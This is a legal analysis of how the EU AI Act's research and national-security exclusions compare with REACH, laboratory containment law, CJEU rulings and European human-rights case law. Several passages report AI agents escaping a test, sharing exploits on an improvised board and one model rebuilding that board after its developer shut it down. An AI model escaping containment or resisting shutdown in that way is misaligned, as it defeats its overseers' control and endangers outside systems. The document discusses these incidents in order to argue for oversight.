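REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, lets a company doing product-oriented research with more than one tonne of a substance get a five-year exemption from registration by notifying the European Chemicals Agency. The agency can attach conditions, such as keeping the substance away from the public, and can extend the exemption. The AI Act has no equivalent, so research on a model is either outside the Act or fully subject to it.

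Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, takes his two tests of scientific research, scale and purpose, from these categories. An OpenAI project to study models' internal workings would probably pass both. It trained models similar in design to the outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their weights to zero to make their computations easier to follow.

The one-tonne limit has no obvious counterpart in AI. The nearest would be a limit on training computation. A limit on a chemical's weight restricts how much can escape, but training computation indicates a model's abilities only roughly, and it is a poor measure of whom the model can affect during an experiment. A fairly small model with internet access can harm outsiders more easily than a huge one on an isolated server.

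Pistillo acknowledges a serious objection to the test of scale, which is that pure science can be enormous. A team of about 3,000 authors at the Large Hadron Collider announced the discovery of the Higgs boson. Future scientific work of that size may depend on the most capable AI models, and the EU's treaties commit the EU to strengthening its scientific base. A strict limit on scale could exclude the research that the EU most wants to encourage.

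He also points out that the GDPR does not mention scale when it describes scientific research. Its recitals ask for a broad reading that includes applied research, privately funded research and "technological development". Comparing the AI Act to the GDPR would help AI labs, since developing a new model is certainly technological development. But REACH is probably the better guide here, because the AI Act's recitals, like REACH, deal with product-oriented research separately.

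The Whaling judgment offers one way to deal with the problem of scale. The judges asked whether the number of whales was reasonable for the programme's scientific aims, and did not set a maximum. The Large Hadron Collider would easily pass such a test, because physicists need a large machine to produce the collisions they want to study. A lab that gives thousands of employees access to a model to study its internal workings would find it much harder to explain why it needs so many users.

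The part of REACH most useful for AI is its requirement of controlled conditions. Pistillo suggests this requirement may explain why scientific research gets lighter regulation, since accidents in a controlled setting should do less damage. Article 2(6) has no such requirement, so a court would have to infer it from the word "scientific".

### Laws that apply inside the laboratory

Some laws start from the opposite assumption and supervise experiments because something might escape. The EU's 2009 directive on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms applies to work behind barriers that limit contact with people and the environment. It makes no exception for research. It works as follows:

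1. The laboratory assesses the risk and assigns the work to one of four classes. If in doubt, it generally applies the stricter protective measures.
2. It notifies the national authority before using its premises for such work for the first time.
3. For work in the two highest classes, it must wait for the authority's consent.
4. Authorities carry out inspections and can require a laboratory to change, suspend or end the work.
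5. The laboratory must report an accident immediately.

This system passes all four tests of supervision before any product exists. Its definition of an accident would also suit AI, because it covers any significant and unintended release that *could* present a hazard. The laboratory must therefore report such a release even if nobody has been harmed. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to report the escape of its agents in July 2026 whether or not it counted as a serious incident under the AI Act.

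The comparison is weaker for sorting work into classes. A laboratory usually knows a good deal about a microbe's parent organism and the gene it is adding, whereas an AI lab may run a test because it does not know what a model can do. The rule about doubtful cases would then put most frontier models in a high class, at least until the first results came in. That may be reasonable, but labs would then need consent for much of their routine testing.

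In aviation, which Küsters contrasts with the AI Act, authorities supervise testing partly by investigating accidents afterwards. In 2011, for example, a Gulfstream G650 crashed on a test flight in New Mexico before the model had been certified, killing all four people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and faulted Gulfstream for, among other things, not properly investigating earlier incidents in which the aircraft had rolled unexpectedly.

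OpenAI also had earlier warnings, but no comparable body had a duty to investigate them. Much of what the public knows comes from the company itself. At a security conference in August 2026, two of its staff described how AI agents had shared working exploits on an improvised message board. After OpenAI shut the board down, a model still running rebuilt it within two days. Küsters welcomes the disclosure but calls companies' willingness to share such details "a weak foundation for a security regime". He suggests that the Commission clarify how labs should report accidents in testing, through the Code of Practice, official guidance or a separate mechanism.

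Accident investigators do not replace a regulator, because they act only after something has gone wrong and aim to prevent the next accident rather than punish anyone. But they can obtain evidence that a company would prefer to keep private, and their findings reach its competitors, who may be about to make the same mistake.

### Own use in the EU Court of Justice

The EU Court of Justice has not yet decided whether a company places an AI model on the market by using it in-house. Two of its product liability rulings deal with the similar question of when a producer has put a product "into circulation".

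In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish hospital prepared a donor kidney for transplant with a defective fluid, which made the kidney unusable. The fluid came from another hospital run by the same public authority. The authority argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation because the fluid had never left its control. The Court disagreed. It read the exemption strictly in order to protect injured people, and held that a producer can put a product into circulation by using it to provide a service.

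*O'Byrne* (2006) is more helpful to a company that keeps a product in-house. The Court held that a product enters circulation when it leaves the production process and enters a marketing process. Transferring a product from a manufacturer to its own subsidiary may not put it into circulation, depending on how closely the two are connected.

Neither case interprets "placing on the market" as the AI Act uses it. *Veedfald* suggests that a lab that uses a model to serve customers cannot avoid the law just because the model never leaves its servers. It offers much less support for covering a model that only writes code for its developer, because the Danish hospital was treating a patient. Recital 97 of the AI Act makes a similar distinction for internal processes.

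### How an AI lab's research would fare

Suppose the lab with a Dublin office, described earlier, claims that its unreleased model is a research tool. Several factors that decided the older cases would affect whether that claim succeeds.

The lab would do better under Article 2(8) than under Article 2(6), which the words "sole purpose" make narrower. Article 2(8)'s phrase "any research, testing or development activity" is at least as broad as the one in *Merck*, and a court could reasonably apply it to a model that the lab tests and then abandons, since failed experiments are also research. But Article 2(8) covers only work before release, and the lab's engineers already use their tool every day.

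Even the Supreme Court's broad ruling in *Merck* did not settle whether a research exemption covers the tools used in research as well as its subject. According to Wiggin and Dana's *Merck KGaA v. Integra Lifesciences* (2005), the Court expressed no view on patented "research tools", which scientists use to study something else. A model that writes training code for its successor is such a tool, so *Merck* gives a lab little help with the use that matters most.

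Under *Madey*, the lab's commercial interest would rule out the exemption, because building AI models is its legitimate business. Even its interpretability research would not qualify, since that work attracts staff and reassures customers. Article 2(6) can hardly be that strict, because no company could then use it. The Whaling judgment is more lenient and allows other motives as long as the science alone justifies the activity. But the whaling treaty lacks the word "sole", which Article 2(6) contains, so a European court would probably adopt a test between the two.

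Japan had to explain its catches and Duke had to prove its defence, and a European court would probably also expect a lab to justify its claim that its activity fits its scientific aims. The lab's usage logs would serve as evidence, as Japan's catch figures did. The claim would be credible if the logs showed that 50 researchers had used the model to test a stated hypothesis, but a research plan would not help much if most of the company had used it to write product code. Publications would also be useful evidence, though the Court in the Whaling case did not require peer review, and a lab may have good security reasons for keeping some results private.

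The rules on chemicals and microbes treat research differently according to how well a laboratory controls exposure. A model on an isolated server with a few trained staff would rate well by that standard, while a coding agent with internet access and permission to edit the company's systems would rate poorly, even if every task it performed were scientific. Apart from the exception for testing in real world conditions, the AI Act's research exclusions do not depend on containment, so a lab with poor containment could still qualify for them.

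## When may a European government say that national security puts an activity outside EU law?

The AI Act's exclusion for military, defence and national security purposes is based on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The same article requires the EU to respect a state's essential functions, including defending its territory and maintaining law and order.

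Governments have tended to read Article 4(2) as meaning that no EU rule binds a measure whose purpose is national security. The EU Court of Justice reads it as a division of responsibilities, under which the EU may not run a state's security policy, but its rules on other subjects, such as privacy or working hours, can still bind a government that acts for security reasons. The Court developed this reading in four judgments from 2020 and 2021.

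### Refusing to take asylum seekers

In September 2015 the Council, where the member states' governments meet, adopted two decisions to relocate people from Italy and Greece to other EU countries if they probably needed international protection. Each country had to state at least every three months how many people it could take quickly. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic did not meet their commitments, and the Commission sued them. According to BRIDGE Network's *Protecting the formal rule of law in the EU's asylum policy*, Poland and Hungary relied on Article 4(2) and on Article 72 of the EU's other main treaty, which preserves states' responsibility for law and order and internal security.

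In April 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that defence in *Judgment in Joined Cases C-715/17, C-718/17 and C-719/17* (2020). PILA's *CJEU says Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic violated EU law* (2020) explains that a government has wide discretion to decide that an asylum seeker is dangerous. But the government has to investigate case by case and have objective, specific evidence about the person, and none of the three governments had done so.

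The Council's relocation decisions had lapsed by the time of the judgment, so it was too late to relocate anyone under them. The blog EU Law Analysis (2020) noted that the judgment therefore had no immediate consequences for the three countries.

### Orders to telecoms companies

On 6 October 2020 the Court decided two cases about traffic and location data, the records of who contacted whom, when and from where. In *Privacy International*, a British campaign group challenged rules that let the government order telecoms companies to pass these records in bulk to the intelligence agencies. In *La Quadrature du Net*, French campaigners and Belgian bar associations, among others, challenged laws that made companies keep the records of all their customers. French law also let the authorities make companies search the data automatically for patterns that might indicate terrorism.

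The governments argued that EU law did not apply at all. The ePrivacy Directive, the law at issue, protects the confidentiality of communications. One article excludes state security activities from the directive's scope, but Article 15(1) lets states restrict confidentiality to protect national security if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. If the exclusion covered every security measure, the conditions in Article 15(1) could never apply to a security measure.

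The Court resolved this by distinguishing what the state does itself, which the exclusion covers, from what it makes companies do, which Article 15(1) covers. The directive therefore does not apply when an intelligence service intercepts communications with its own equipment and imposes no duty on a telecoms company, but it does apply when the state orders a company to keep or hand over data. The Court added that a national security purpose does not by itself "render EU law inapplicable".

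Having established that EU law applied, the Court limited what governments could order:

- **Bulk transfer.** A state may not require companies to carry out "general and indiscriminate transmission" of the data to intelligence agencies, even for national security, under the ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union (2020) in *Privacy International*.
- **Bulk retention.** A state may order companies to keep everyone's data only while it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must have a time limit, though the state can extend it if the threat persists, and a court or independent body must be able to review it.
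- **Automated analysis.** The same kind of threat can justify it. A person must re-examine any positive result before the authorities act on it against someone.

The Court's press release on both cases, *Judgments in Case C-623/17, Privacy International* (2020), presents bulk retention as an exception to a general ban. The exception is large, because a government that can show a serious threat may still collect data about people it does not suspect of anything.

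### What counts as national security

*La Quadrature du Net* also defined national security for the EU as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. That includes preventing and punishing acts, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's "fundamental constitutional, political, economic or social structures".

The Court held that threats to national security differ in nature and seriousness from the general risk of disturbances that affect public security. The difference matters because EU law covers public security and the fight against crime. In later cases the Court held that neither road safety nor the organisation of the courts was a matter of national security. A government therefore cannot call something a matter of national security just because it considers it important.

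The boundary between national security and public security is much less clear. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou point out in *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* that the Court has defined public security in very similar terms, mentioning threats to "the survival of the population" and to military interests. Terrorism belongs to both categories. The two scholars suggest that the real difference may be timing, since a threat to national security is present or foreseeable, whereas the risk to public security is general and permanent.

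That test is hard to apply to a product. A government can decide whether it faces a serious threat when it orders a company to keep data for a year. But a developer that sells an AI system cannot know which threats its customer will face over the system's life, as Vogiatzoglou pointed out on Verfassungsblog. If the customer uses the same tool to look for terrorists this year and drug dealers next year, the tool's legal status changes.

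### A Slovenian soldier's working hours

In *B.K. v Slovenia*, decided in July 2021, the Court applied the same approach to the armed forces. Between February 2014 and July 2015, B.K., a non-commissioned officer, did seven days of continuous guard duty a month, during which he had to stay at his barracks. The defence ministry treated eight hours of each day as working time and paid him 20% of his basic salary for the rest, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-742/19* (2021). He claimed overtime under EU rules on working time.

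The Court held that Article 4(2) does not put the organisation of soldiers' working time outside EU law. The EU has to respect the main tasks of armed forces, and its rules must not hinder those tasks. But it does not follow that every decision about how to organise an army escapes those rules. The Court therefore sorted military work by activity. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *CJEU Case C-742/19 / Judgment* (2021) lists four situations in which the working time directive does not cover a soldier's security work:

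1. The work is part of initial or operational training, or of an actual military operation.
2. The work is so particular that no staff rota could comply with the directive.
3. Exceptional events require measures to protect the community that full compliance would jeopardise.
4. Having to set up a rota would inevitably harm actual military operations.

Administration, maintenance, repair and health services do not normally fall outside EU law on national security grounds, nor do services relating to public order and prosecution. They do if soldiers carry them out as part of an operation or during preparations immediately before one.

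The judgment established that EU law could apply to a soldier in barracks, but it did not give B.K. a right to the money he had asked for. The Court left the Slovenian courts to decide which category his guard duty belonged to. It also held that the directive does not govern pay, so Slovenia could pay him less for the hours when he was only on call, even if all his hours counted as working time.

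The judgment depended partly on the wording of EU health and safety law, which makes an exception where the particular nature of an activity such as military service "inevitably" conflicts with the rules. The AI Act contains no such test, but the judgment is still a useful guide to the phrase "military purposes". An army plainly has a military purpose when it uses an AI system to choose targets, but its claim to one is much weaker when it uses a system to sort applications for office jobs, because any large employer would use it for the same reason.

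### The state's own work and work it gives to companies

The distinction between state activity and company activity is clearest for telecoms data. In a 2009 case about an earlier EU law on data retention, the Court treated companies' storage of data as a commercial matter, separate from any later use by the police. In 2016 it held that EU law also covered the authorities' access, since companies kept the data only so that the authorities could use them. Those cases concerned crime, and in 2020 the Court extended the reasoning to national security.

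Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou welcome the result but call the reasoning circular and poorly substantiated. They object mainly that the Court's test depends on who processes the data when states and companies increasingly do security work together. They give two examples:

- **Pegasus** is spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. It gives complete access to a target's phone, including encrypted messages, and the target does not have to click on anything. If an intelligence service buys Pegasus and uses it itself, no telecoms company has to process anything, so the use probably falls outside EU law. This surveillance can reveal far more about a person than the phone records in *Privacy International*.
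- **Palantir** sells software that links records from many databases. Police in the German state of Hesse used it on three main police databases and on other sources, including telecoms data. EU law on police data covers such use. If an intelligence service used similar software, a narrow reading of the Court's cases would leave it outside EU law. A broader reading would include it because intelligence services share data with police forces and EU agencies.

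Both examples resemble the case of an AI lab that supplies a model to an intelligence service, which then decides how to use it. The Court's distinction between state and company is reasonably clear when a government orders a company to process its customers' data, but the Court did not design it for a company that sells software to the government.

Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou would replace the distinction with a test based on who is affected. EU fundamental rights would apply if a measure interferes with a person's data, whether an agency or a company carries it out. This test would cover Pegasus, but it would also bring purely governmental surveillance under EU law. The member states are very unlikely to accept that, given how they reacted to the more modest rulings of 2020.

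### How France responded

The French case went back to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which had asked the EU Court whether the right to security and states' responsibility for national security might justify blanket retention. The EU Court had largely rejected that justification, and the French government urged the Conseil d'État to treat the ruling as beyond the EU's powers.

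The Conseil d'État refused, holding that it could not review whether the EU Court had exceeded its powers. But it checked that applying EU law would not jeopardise the requirements of the French Constitution. In April 2021 it ruled that the existing threat to national security justified the general retention of data (Conseil d'État, *Connection data*, 2021). France could therefore use the exception that the EU Court had created to keep the practice that its opponents had gone to court to stop.

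*France's highest court validates mass surveillance in the long term*, by the digital rights network EDRi, called this a "security Frexit" and accused the Conseil d'État of disregarding European case law. That goes somewhat too far, because the Conseil d'État applied an exception that the EU Court had written, and EDRi itself acknowledges that some of the challenged decrees were struck down. According to Simon's *Des données juridiques complexes sur la conservation des données numériques* (2021), the French government also had to amend an intelligence bill on 12 May, two weeks after ministers had discussed it, to take account of the ruling.

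EDRi's worry about the long term is more convincing. The threat of terrorism rarely ends on a particular date, and a government can renew a temporary order for as long as it can show that the threat continues. Whether the exception becomes permanent depends on how sceptically national courts examine each renewal.

In April 2024 the EU Court decided a second case brought by La Quadrature du Net, about a French authority that wanted to match internet addresses with subscribers' names to act against online copyright infringement. In 2020 the Court had allowed companies to keep everyone's internet addresses only for serious purposes such as protecting national security and fighting serious crime. In the 2024 case it allowed this for ordinary offences too, if companies store the addresses separately from other data so that nobody can build a detailed picture of a person's life. Where matching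 could still reveal such details, a court or independent body must approve it in advance.

The 2024 case did not concern national security, and the Court kept all its jurisdiction but relaxed the rules it enforces. Across these cases, EU law has changed what governments must justify more than what they do. France, for example, kept blanket retention but had to tie it to a specific threat. This is a real gain for supervision, because a government that has to give reasons can lose in court, but only a modest gain for the people whose data the companies keep.

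### "Regardless of the type of entity"

France and other member states also resisted the rulings through the EU's legislative process. In 2021 the Council proposed to exclude national security activities from a planned ePrivacy Regulation, whether a public authority or "a private operator acting at the request of a public ..." carried them out. That regulation never became law, but a similar clause entered the AI Act. According to Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou, this followed fierce negotiations in which France led the states that refused to give way.

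The exclusion in Article 2(3) applies "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work, which removes the distinction the Court relied on in 2020. The table compares the results for a tool that an intelligence service uses only for national security with those for a similar tool that the police use.

| Who uses the AI tool | EU privacy and data protection law | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence service, on data it intercepted itself | Does not apply | Does not apply |
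| A telecoms company, on its customers' data, by order of the service | Applies to the company | Does not apply |
| An intelligence service that bought the tool from a company | Disputed | Does not apply |
| A police force, against ordinary crime | Applies | Applies |

Vogiatzoglou writes on Verfassungsblog that the clause "arguably" goes against the Court's case law. In her view, the Court has limited the national security exception to purely governmental activity. The case law is part of the EU's primary law, the level of the treaties, so legislation such as the AI Act cannot override it. The Court could therefore bring the Act's scope back into line with the case law if a suitable case reached it.

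The EU may leave a field unregulated even where it has the power to act. It did not have to adopt an AI Act, so it could adopt one that does not cover companies supplying intelligence services. In 2020 the Court interpreted a directive that already regulated telecoms companies and set conditions for security measures. It held that governments could not use Article 4(2) to escape rules the EU had made, but not that the EU must make such rules for every company that does security work.

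The reply seems right about whether the clause is valid. Vogiatzoglou's strongest answer would be that the Court's rulings also rest on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the legislature cannot set aside. But the Charter binds member states only when they act within the scope of EU law, and scholars disagree about whether it covers national security activities that legislation excludes. The argument is also stronger for privacy than for AI safety, because an exclusion from privacy law removes a protection people already had, while the AI Act's exclusion only leaves some systems outside new product rules.

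Her argument is more persuasive about how to interpret the clause. A legislature can exclude national security, but the Court decides what "national security" and "exclusively" mean in an EU law. A study for the European Parliament's inquiry into Pegasus similarly concluded that the nature of state activities is a question of EU law. Courts could therefore interpret the exclusion narrowly without declaring any of it invalid.

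EU data protection law also applies where the AI Act does not. Vogiatzoglou argues that when an intelligence service's AI system uses personal data that a telecoms company or police force first collected, EU law still protects those data. But data protection law was not written to control what a model can do. A regulator could use it to ask why a lab had trained a model on phone records, but would have hardly any grounds to ask whether the model could escape from its test environment.

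### The Commission's guidance

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, give the Commission's own non-binding interpretation of the exclusion in Article 2(3). The guidelines concern practices that the Act bans, such as certain uses of live facial recognition by police.

The Commission accepts that the exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on who uses it. If an intelligence agency asks a private company to gather intelligence with live facial recognition, the Act does not apply to that use. Here the Commission follows the Act's wording and does not apply the Court's distinction between states and companies.

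The rules are stricter for systems with mixed purposes. If a company offers a facial recognition system for both police work and national security, the system must comply with the Act, although the Act does not cover an intelligence agency's use of it for national security. A military system also comes under the Act if someone uses it, even temporarily, for policing or humanitarian work. Whoever uses it this way must first check that it complies. The Commission also says the Act covers the activities of EU security agencies such as Europol and Frontex.

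The Commission's guidelines overstate the judgment in *Privacy International* by leaving words out of a quotation. The Court wrote that "the mere fact that" a measure protects national security cannot make EU law inapplicable. Without those words, the quotation means that no national security measure can ever make EU law inapplicable. Read literally, that would leave Article 2(3) with almost nothing to exclude. The Commission plainly does not hold that view, since it gives examples of excluded uses in the same section.

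The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, do not discuss Article 2(3) in their general part, but their approach to intended purpose could affect how authorities apply that article. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk category just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes them. By the same logic, labelling a contract "for national security use only" should not be enough to exempt the system if the supplier also advertises it to police forces.

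But an activity that loses the exclusion does not come under supervision immediately. The duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include many police and border systems, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and became enforceable that August, but by early 2026 no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

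### Testing a government's claim

Suppose an interior ministry licenses a model from an AI lab and builds a tool that ranks asylum seekers by how dangerous they might be. The ministry says that because the tool serves national security, neither the ministry nor the lab has duties under the AI Act for it. Campaigners feared this kind of claim when the EU adopted Article 2(3), and they gave border management as an example.

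Under the Court's case law, the ministry would probably lose. Screening everyone who applies for asylum is mostly a matter of migration and public security, even if a few applicants turn out to be terrorists. The ministry would need to connect the tool to threats that could seriously destabilise the country. Proof about terrorism would not be enough if officials also used the tool to detect forged documents or benefit fraud, because it would then no longer serve national security exclusively.

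The claim would be much stronger if only the intelligence service used the tool, and only to look for members of a particular terrorist group. The exclusion would then also cover the lab for that system, because it applies to any type of entity. But the lab would keep its duties for an underlying model already on the EU market, because the exclusion covers only the system.

A court could test a government's claim only if someone brought a case. Telecoms companies knew about the French retention orders, and campaigners could challenge the published laws behind them. The AI Act, however, does not require a ministry or its supplier to tell anyone that it is relying on the national security exclusion in Article 2(3). National authorities are supposed to police the exclusion, and Vogiatzoglou, on Verfassungsblog, expects their approaches to differ. An authority cannot ask about the purpose of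 an AI tool it has never heard of, and a ministry with a weak claim to the exclusion has no reason to disclose the tool.

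## What oversight do human rights treaties require of secret or dangerous activities?

A ministry that uses a secret AI tool may be exempt from the AI Act, but it must still comply with the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that binds the member states of the Council of Europe. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU's Court of Justice, hears complaints under the treaty.

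Unlike the AI Act, the European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security from its scope. Article 8, which protects private life and correspondence, lists national security among the purposes for which a state may interfere with those rights, but the Strasbourg Court reviews whether the state's justification is good enough.

The treaty binds states, not companies. The Court's rulings on secret surveillance limit what a state may do with a lab's model. Its rulings on industrial hazards could also require a state to regulate the lab.

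### Secret surveillance from Klass to Zakharov

*Klass v Germany* (1978) concerned a law that let German authorities open mail and listen to phone calls to protect the country against "imminent dangers". The applicants could not show that anyone had monitored them, and the government told the European Court of Human Rights that nobody had. The Court heard the case anyway, reasoning that people could otherwise lose a right simply because the state kept the violation secret. The law also affected everyone who used the post or a telephone, since the authorities could monitor any of them.

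The Court interpreted the security exception narrowly. States may not respond to espionage and terrorism with "whatever measures they deem appropriate", and any system of secret surveillance needs effective guarantees against abuse.

Germany had enough safeguards. The head of an agency had to apply in writing and give reasons, a minister had to approve, and each order lasted at most three months. An official qualified to be a judge examined the material before the agency received it. The minister reported at least every six months to five members of parliament, including some from the opposition, and every month to an independent commission that could make him end the surveillance. The Court would have preferred a judge to supervise the system but did not insist on one, and it found no violation.

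The Court ruled unanimously against Russia in a similar case, *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), about the secret interception of mobile phone calls. It agreed with Zakharov that Russian law did too little to prevent arbitrary or abusive surveillance, according to IJRC's *European Court* (2016). Human Rights Law Centre's *Secret surveillance in Russia violates the right to privacy* explains that the Court again accepted that the mere existence of secret surveillance can make someone a victim, if certain conditions are met.

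### What the Court requires at each stage

The most detailed requirements come from the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). Journalists and campaigners brought the case after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed British and American surveillance programmes. One of the British programmes was bulk interception, in which an agency collects communications in very large volumes and then searches them.

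The Court accepted that a state may choose to run such a system against serious external threats. But it gave states less freedom in how they run one, and it required "end-to-end safeguards", from the first approval to the handling of complaints.

| Stage | What the Court requires | What the UK did |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an operation | A body independent of the executive, not necessarily a court, approves it knowing its purpose and the communication routes involved | A minister approved it |
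| Choosing search terms | The approval identifies at least the categories of search terms | Warrant applications left out the categories |
| Searching for a particular person, for example by email address | The agency records its reasons, and someone separate checks them before the search | Analysts recorded their reasons, but nobody had to approve the search first |
| Using, storing, sharing and deleting material | An independent authority supervises each stage, with detailed records to examine | An independent commissioner supervised the agencies |
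| Handling complaints | An independent body gives reasoned, binding decisions on matters such as ending unlawful interception and destroying the material | A specialist tribunal heard complaints |

The Court praised the commissioner and the tribunal, but their work did not make up for the defects in the first three stages. It found unanimously that bulk interception had violated Article 8. According to the European Court of Human Rights' press release on the case, *UK surveillance regime* (2021), the rules for obtaining communications data from telecoms companies also violated Article 8. Both sets of rules violated freedom of expression, partly because they did too little to protect journalists' confidential material. By 12 votes to 5, the Court upheld the rules for requesting intercepted material from foreign governments. The judgment concerned a 2000 law that Parliament had since replaced.

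Bulk interception is among the most secret government activities, yet the Court expects people outside the executive to approve it, examine the records and be able to stop it. They can do this without telling the public or the people under surveillance. A state could have inspectors with security clearance carry out similar checks on a secret AI model.

The same safeguards should apply if an intelligence service uses an AI model to decide which intercepted messages to read, even though the AI Act would not. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) reports that France already uses algorithms to search communications metadata for signs of terrorism, and that a 2024 law authorised an experimental algorithm to look for foreign interference.

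The requirement about search terms would be the hardest to adapt, because a model that flags unusual patterns may have no list of terms to approve. The service would presumably have to explain what kinds of behaviour the model flags, and give a reason beyond the model's score for singling out a particular person.

### Who could complain about an internal model?

These cases help people whose messages a state might read. They offer much less to someone worried about a model that a company uses only in-house, because an applicant must claim to be the victim of a violation. That was fairly easy in *Klass*, where the law affected everyone with a telephone. The unreleased model in the Dublin example writes training code and doesn't read strangers' messages or make decisions about them, so it is hard to say whose rights it affects.

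If one of the lab's engineers complained that the company stores her conversations with the model, a ruling would address her privacy but not whether the model is safe.

A model that escapes from a test is more likely to have a victim. If OpenAI's agents had copied a European woman's personal data from Hugging Face, she could argue that her government had failed to protect her privacy, but only if she learned about the break-in. Her complaint would have to be against the state, because the European Court of Human Rights cannot hear a case against OpenAI.

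Governments have cited national security to withhold information even about algorithms used in ordinary public services. Prabu and Wisniak describe BOSCO, a Spanish system that decides who receives help with electricity bills. In 2018 the campaign group Civio asked for its source code, and the government refused on national security grounds. Spain's Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2025 and ordered the government to provide access to the code. Serbia's government gave the same reason for refusing to show the national equality commissioner an algorithm used in social services.

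Civio won because it knew that BOSCO existed and because a court was willing to examine the government's claim. Outsiders may not know that an unannounced model exists.

### The duty to regulate dangerous activities

A state can also violate the European Convention on Human Rights by failing to control a danger that someone else creates. Article 2, which protects the right to life, requires states to take appropriate steps to protect people within their jurisdiction. In the leading case, *Öneryildiz v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights applied this duty to life-threatening activities "whether public or not".

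On 28 April 1993, methane exploded at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul, killing nine of the applicant's relatives, who lived nearby. Experts had warned almost two years earlier that the tip had no means of preventing an explosion. The city council had opposed first an official recommendation to bring the site up to standard and then an attempt to close it temporarily.

Turkey argued for a restrictive reading of Article 2, since otherwise merely living near an airport or a nuclear power station might count as a violation. The Court replied that the remoteness of a risk affects whether a state is responsible, but does not put the activity outside Article 2. It held that a state's rules on a dangerous activity must:

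- govern its licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision
- make those involved take practical measures to protect people
- provide ways to identify faults in the process and errors by those responsible.

The Court also put particular emphasis on the public's right to information.

Turkey had safety rules, but the tip did not comply with them and there was no coherent system of supervision to enforce them. The authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to people living nearby, and they could have installed a gas-extraction system at reasonable cost. The Court found a further violation in Turkey's response to the deaths. A Turkish court had given two mayors suspended fines equivalent to about €9.70 for neglecting their duties, without deciding whether they were responsible for the deaths.

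An applicant may be able to bring a claim before any accident happens. In *Taşkın and Others v. Turkey* (2004), a case about the use of a toxic substance in mining, the Court found a violation of Article 8. It applied the article to private activities that only put people at risk of exposure to dangerous effects.

### Could the duty cover AI?

The duty to regulate fits frontier AI better than the surveillance cases do, because it covers private activities and does not depend on whether a product is on the market. A government also could not defend itself by pointing out that the AI Act excludes testing, because the applicant's complaint would be that no law adequately controlled the danger.

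It is unclear whether any court has applied this duty to AI. A claimant under Article 2 would have to show that the activity endangers lives. This would be hard to show for a model that only writes training code, but easier for a test in which agents with hacking skills might reach a hospital's network.

The government must also have known, or had reason to know, about the danger. After the break-ins of July 2026, a government would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen a model escaping from a test. But those incidents involved stolen access and data, which falls short of a known risk to life. The claim would be stronger if a regulator had received a specific warning about a particular lab, as the Turkish authorities had about the rubbish tip.

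The hardest part might be showing who is exposed. People living beside a rubbish tip are easy to identify, but an AI agent on the internet could reach almost anyone. A court might treat everyone as exposed, much as *Klass* treated everyone with a telephone as affected by surveillance, or it might equally decide that a risk shared by the whole population is a matter for parliament. The second outcome seems more likely while the harm remains hypothetical, because surveillance laws, by contrast, already affect people who use phones.

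Even then, the Court would leave the government much choice. In *Öneryıldız* it accepted that states have wide discretion in difficult technical fields and that it must not impose an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on them. A demand that the state prevent all harm from AI would almost certainly fail, so an applicant would do best to ask for a specific, affordable measure, such as a rule that labs must isolate dangerous tests from the internet and report any escape.

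The duty also has geographic limits. Ireland might have to regulate what the lab does in Dublin, but the Strasbourg Court has no power over how the United States regulates a lab's servers in California, because the United States is not a party to the treaty.

If a dangerous activity causes a death for which public authorities may be responsible, they must promptly begin an independent investigation without waiting for the family to ask. The investigation must look for regulatory failures as well as the immediate cause. The Court reasoned that public authorities are often the only people who know enough to explain such an accident. With an AI model, the company would hold much of that knowledge, so an effective investigation would need the power to obtain its records.

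### How the AI Convention came to leave out defence

The Council of Europe's human rights treaty has no general defence exclusion, but its Framework Convention on AI does. An early draft from 2022 exempted the design, development and use of AI systems "for purposes related to national defense", apparently because the organisation's founding statute limits its role in defence matters.

In *Opinion on the implications of the exclusion from new binding European instruments*, Korff (2022), an emeritus professor of international law, called the exemption "reprehensible" and wanted the drafters to delete it. He pointed out that the statute had not stopped the organisation's human rights treaties from applying to military matters. Some of those treaties expressly mention armed conflict. The Strasbourg Court's case law supports him, since the judges in *Öneryıldız* cited an earlier case about nuclear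 tests as one where Article 2 applied.

Other critics focused on national security. In August 2023, negotiators were considering exclusions for both defence and national security. In *Potential loopholes in new European legislation* (2023), written with the campaign Stop Killer Robots, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which also published Korff's opinion, warned that month of a "huge regulatory gap". The following month, the Conference of INGOs, which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, argued in a position paper published by ECNL (2023) that a blanket exemption was unjustifiable because existing treaties already let states restrict rights for national security, provided the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate.

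The final text kept both exemptions, but according to the explanatory report, other international law continues to apply. For national security, the report refers to the European Convention on Human Rights and the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, as Vogiatzoglou notes on Verfassungsblog.

This answers part of Korff's objection. He warned that the exemption would mean a "fundamental retreat" of European treaty law, including the human rights convention, but a new treaty that leaves out defence does not amend an older one that covers it. The explanatory report does not address his better point, that the statute never required the exclusion. The older treaties are also a poor replacement for rules written for AI, because they contain no specific requirements for testing or documenting a model and usually depend on a victim coming forward.

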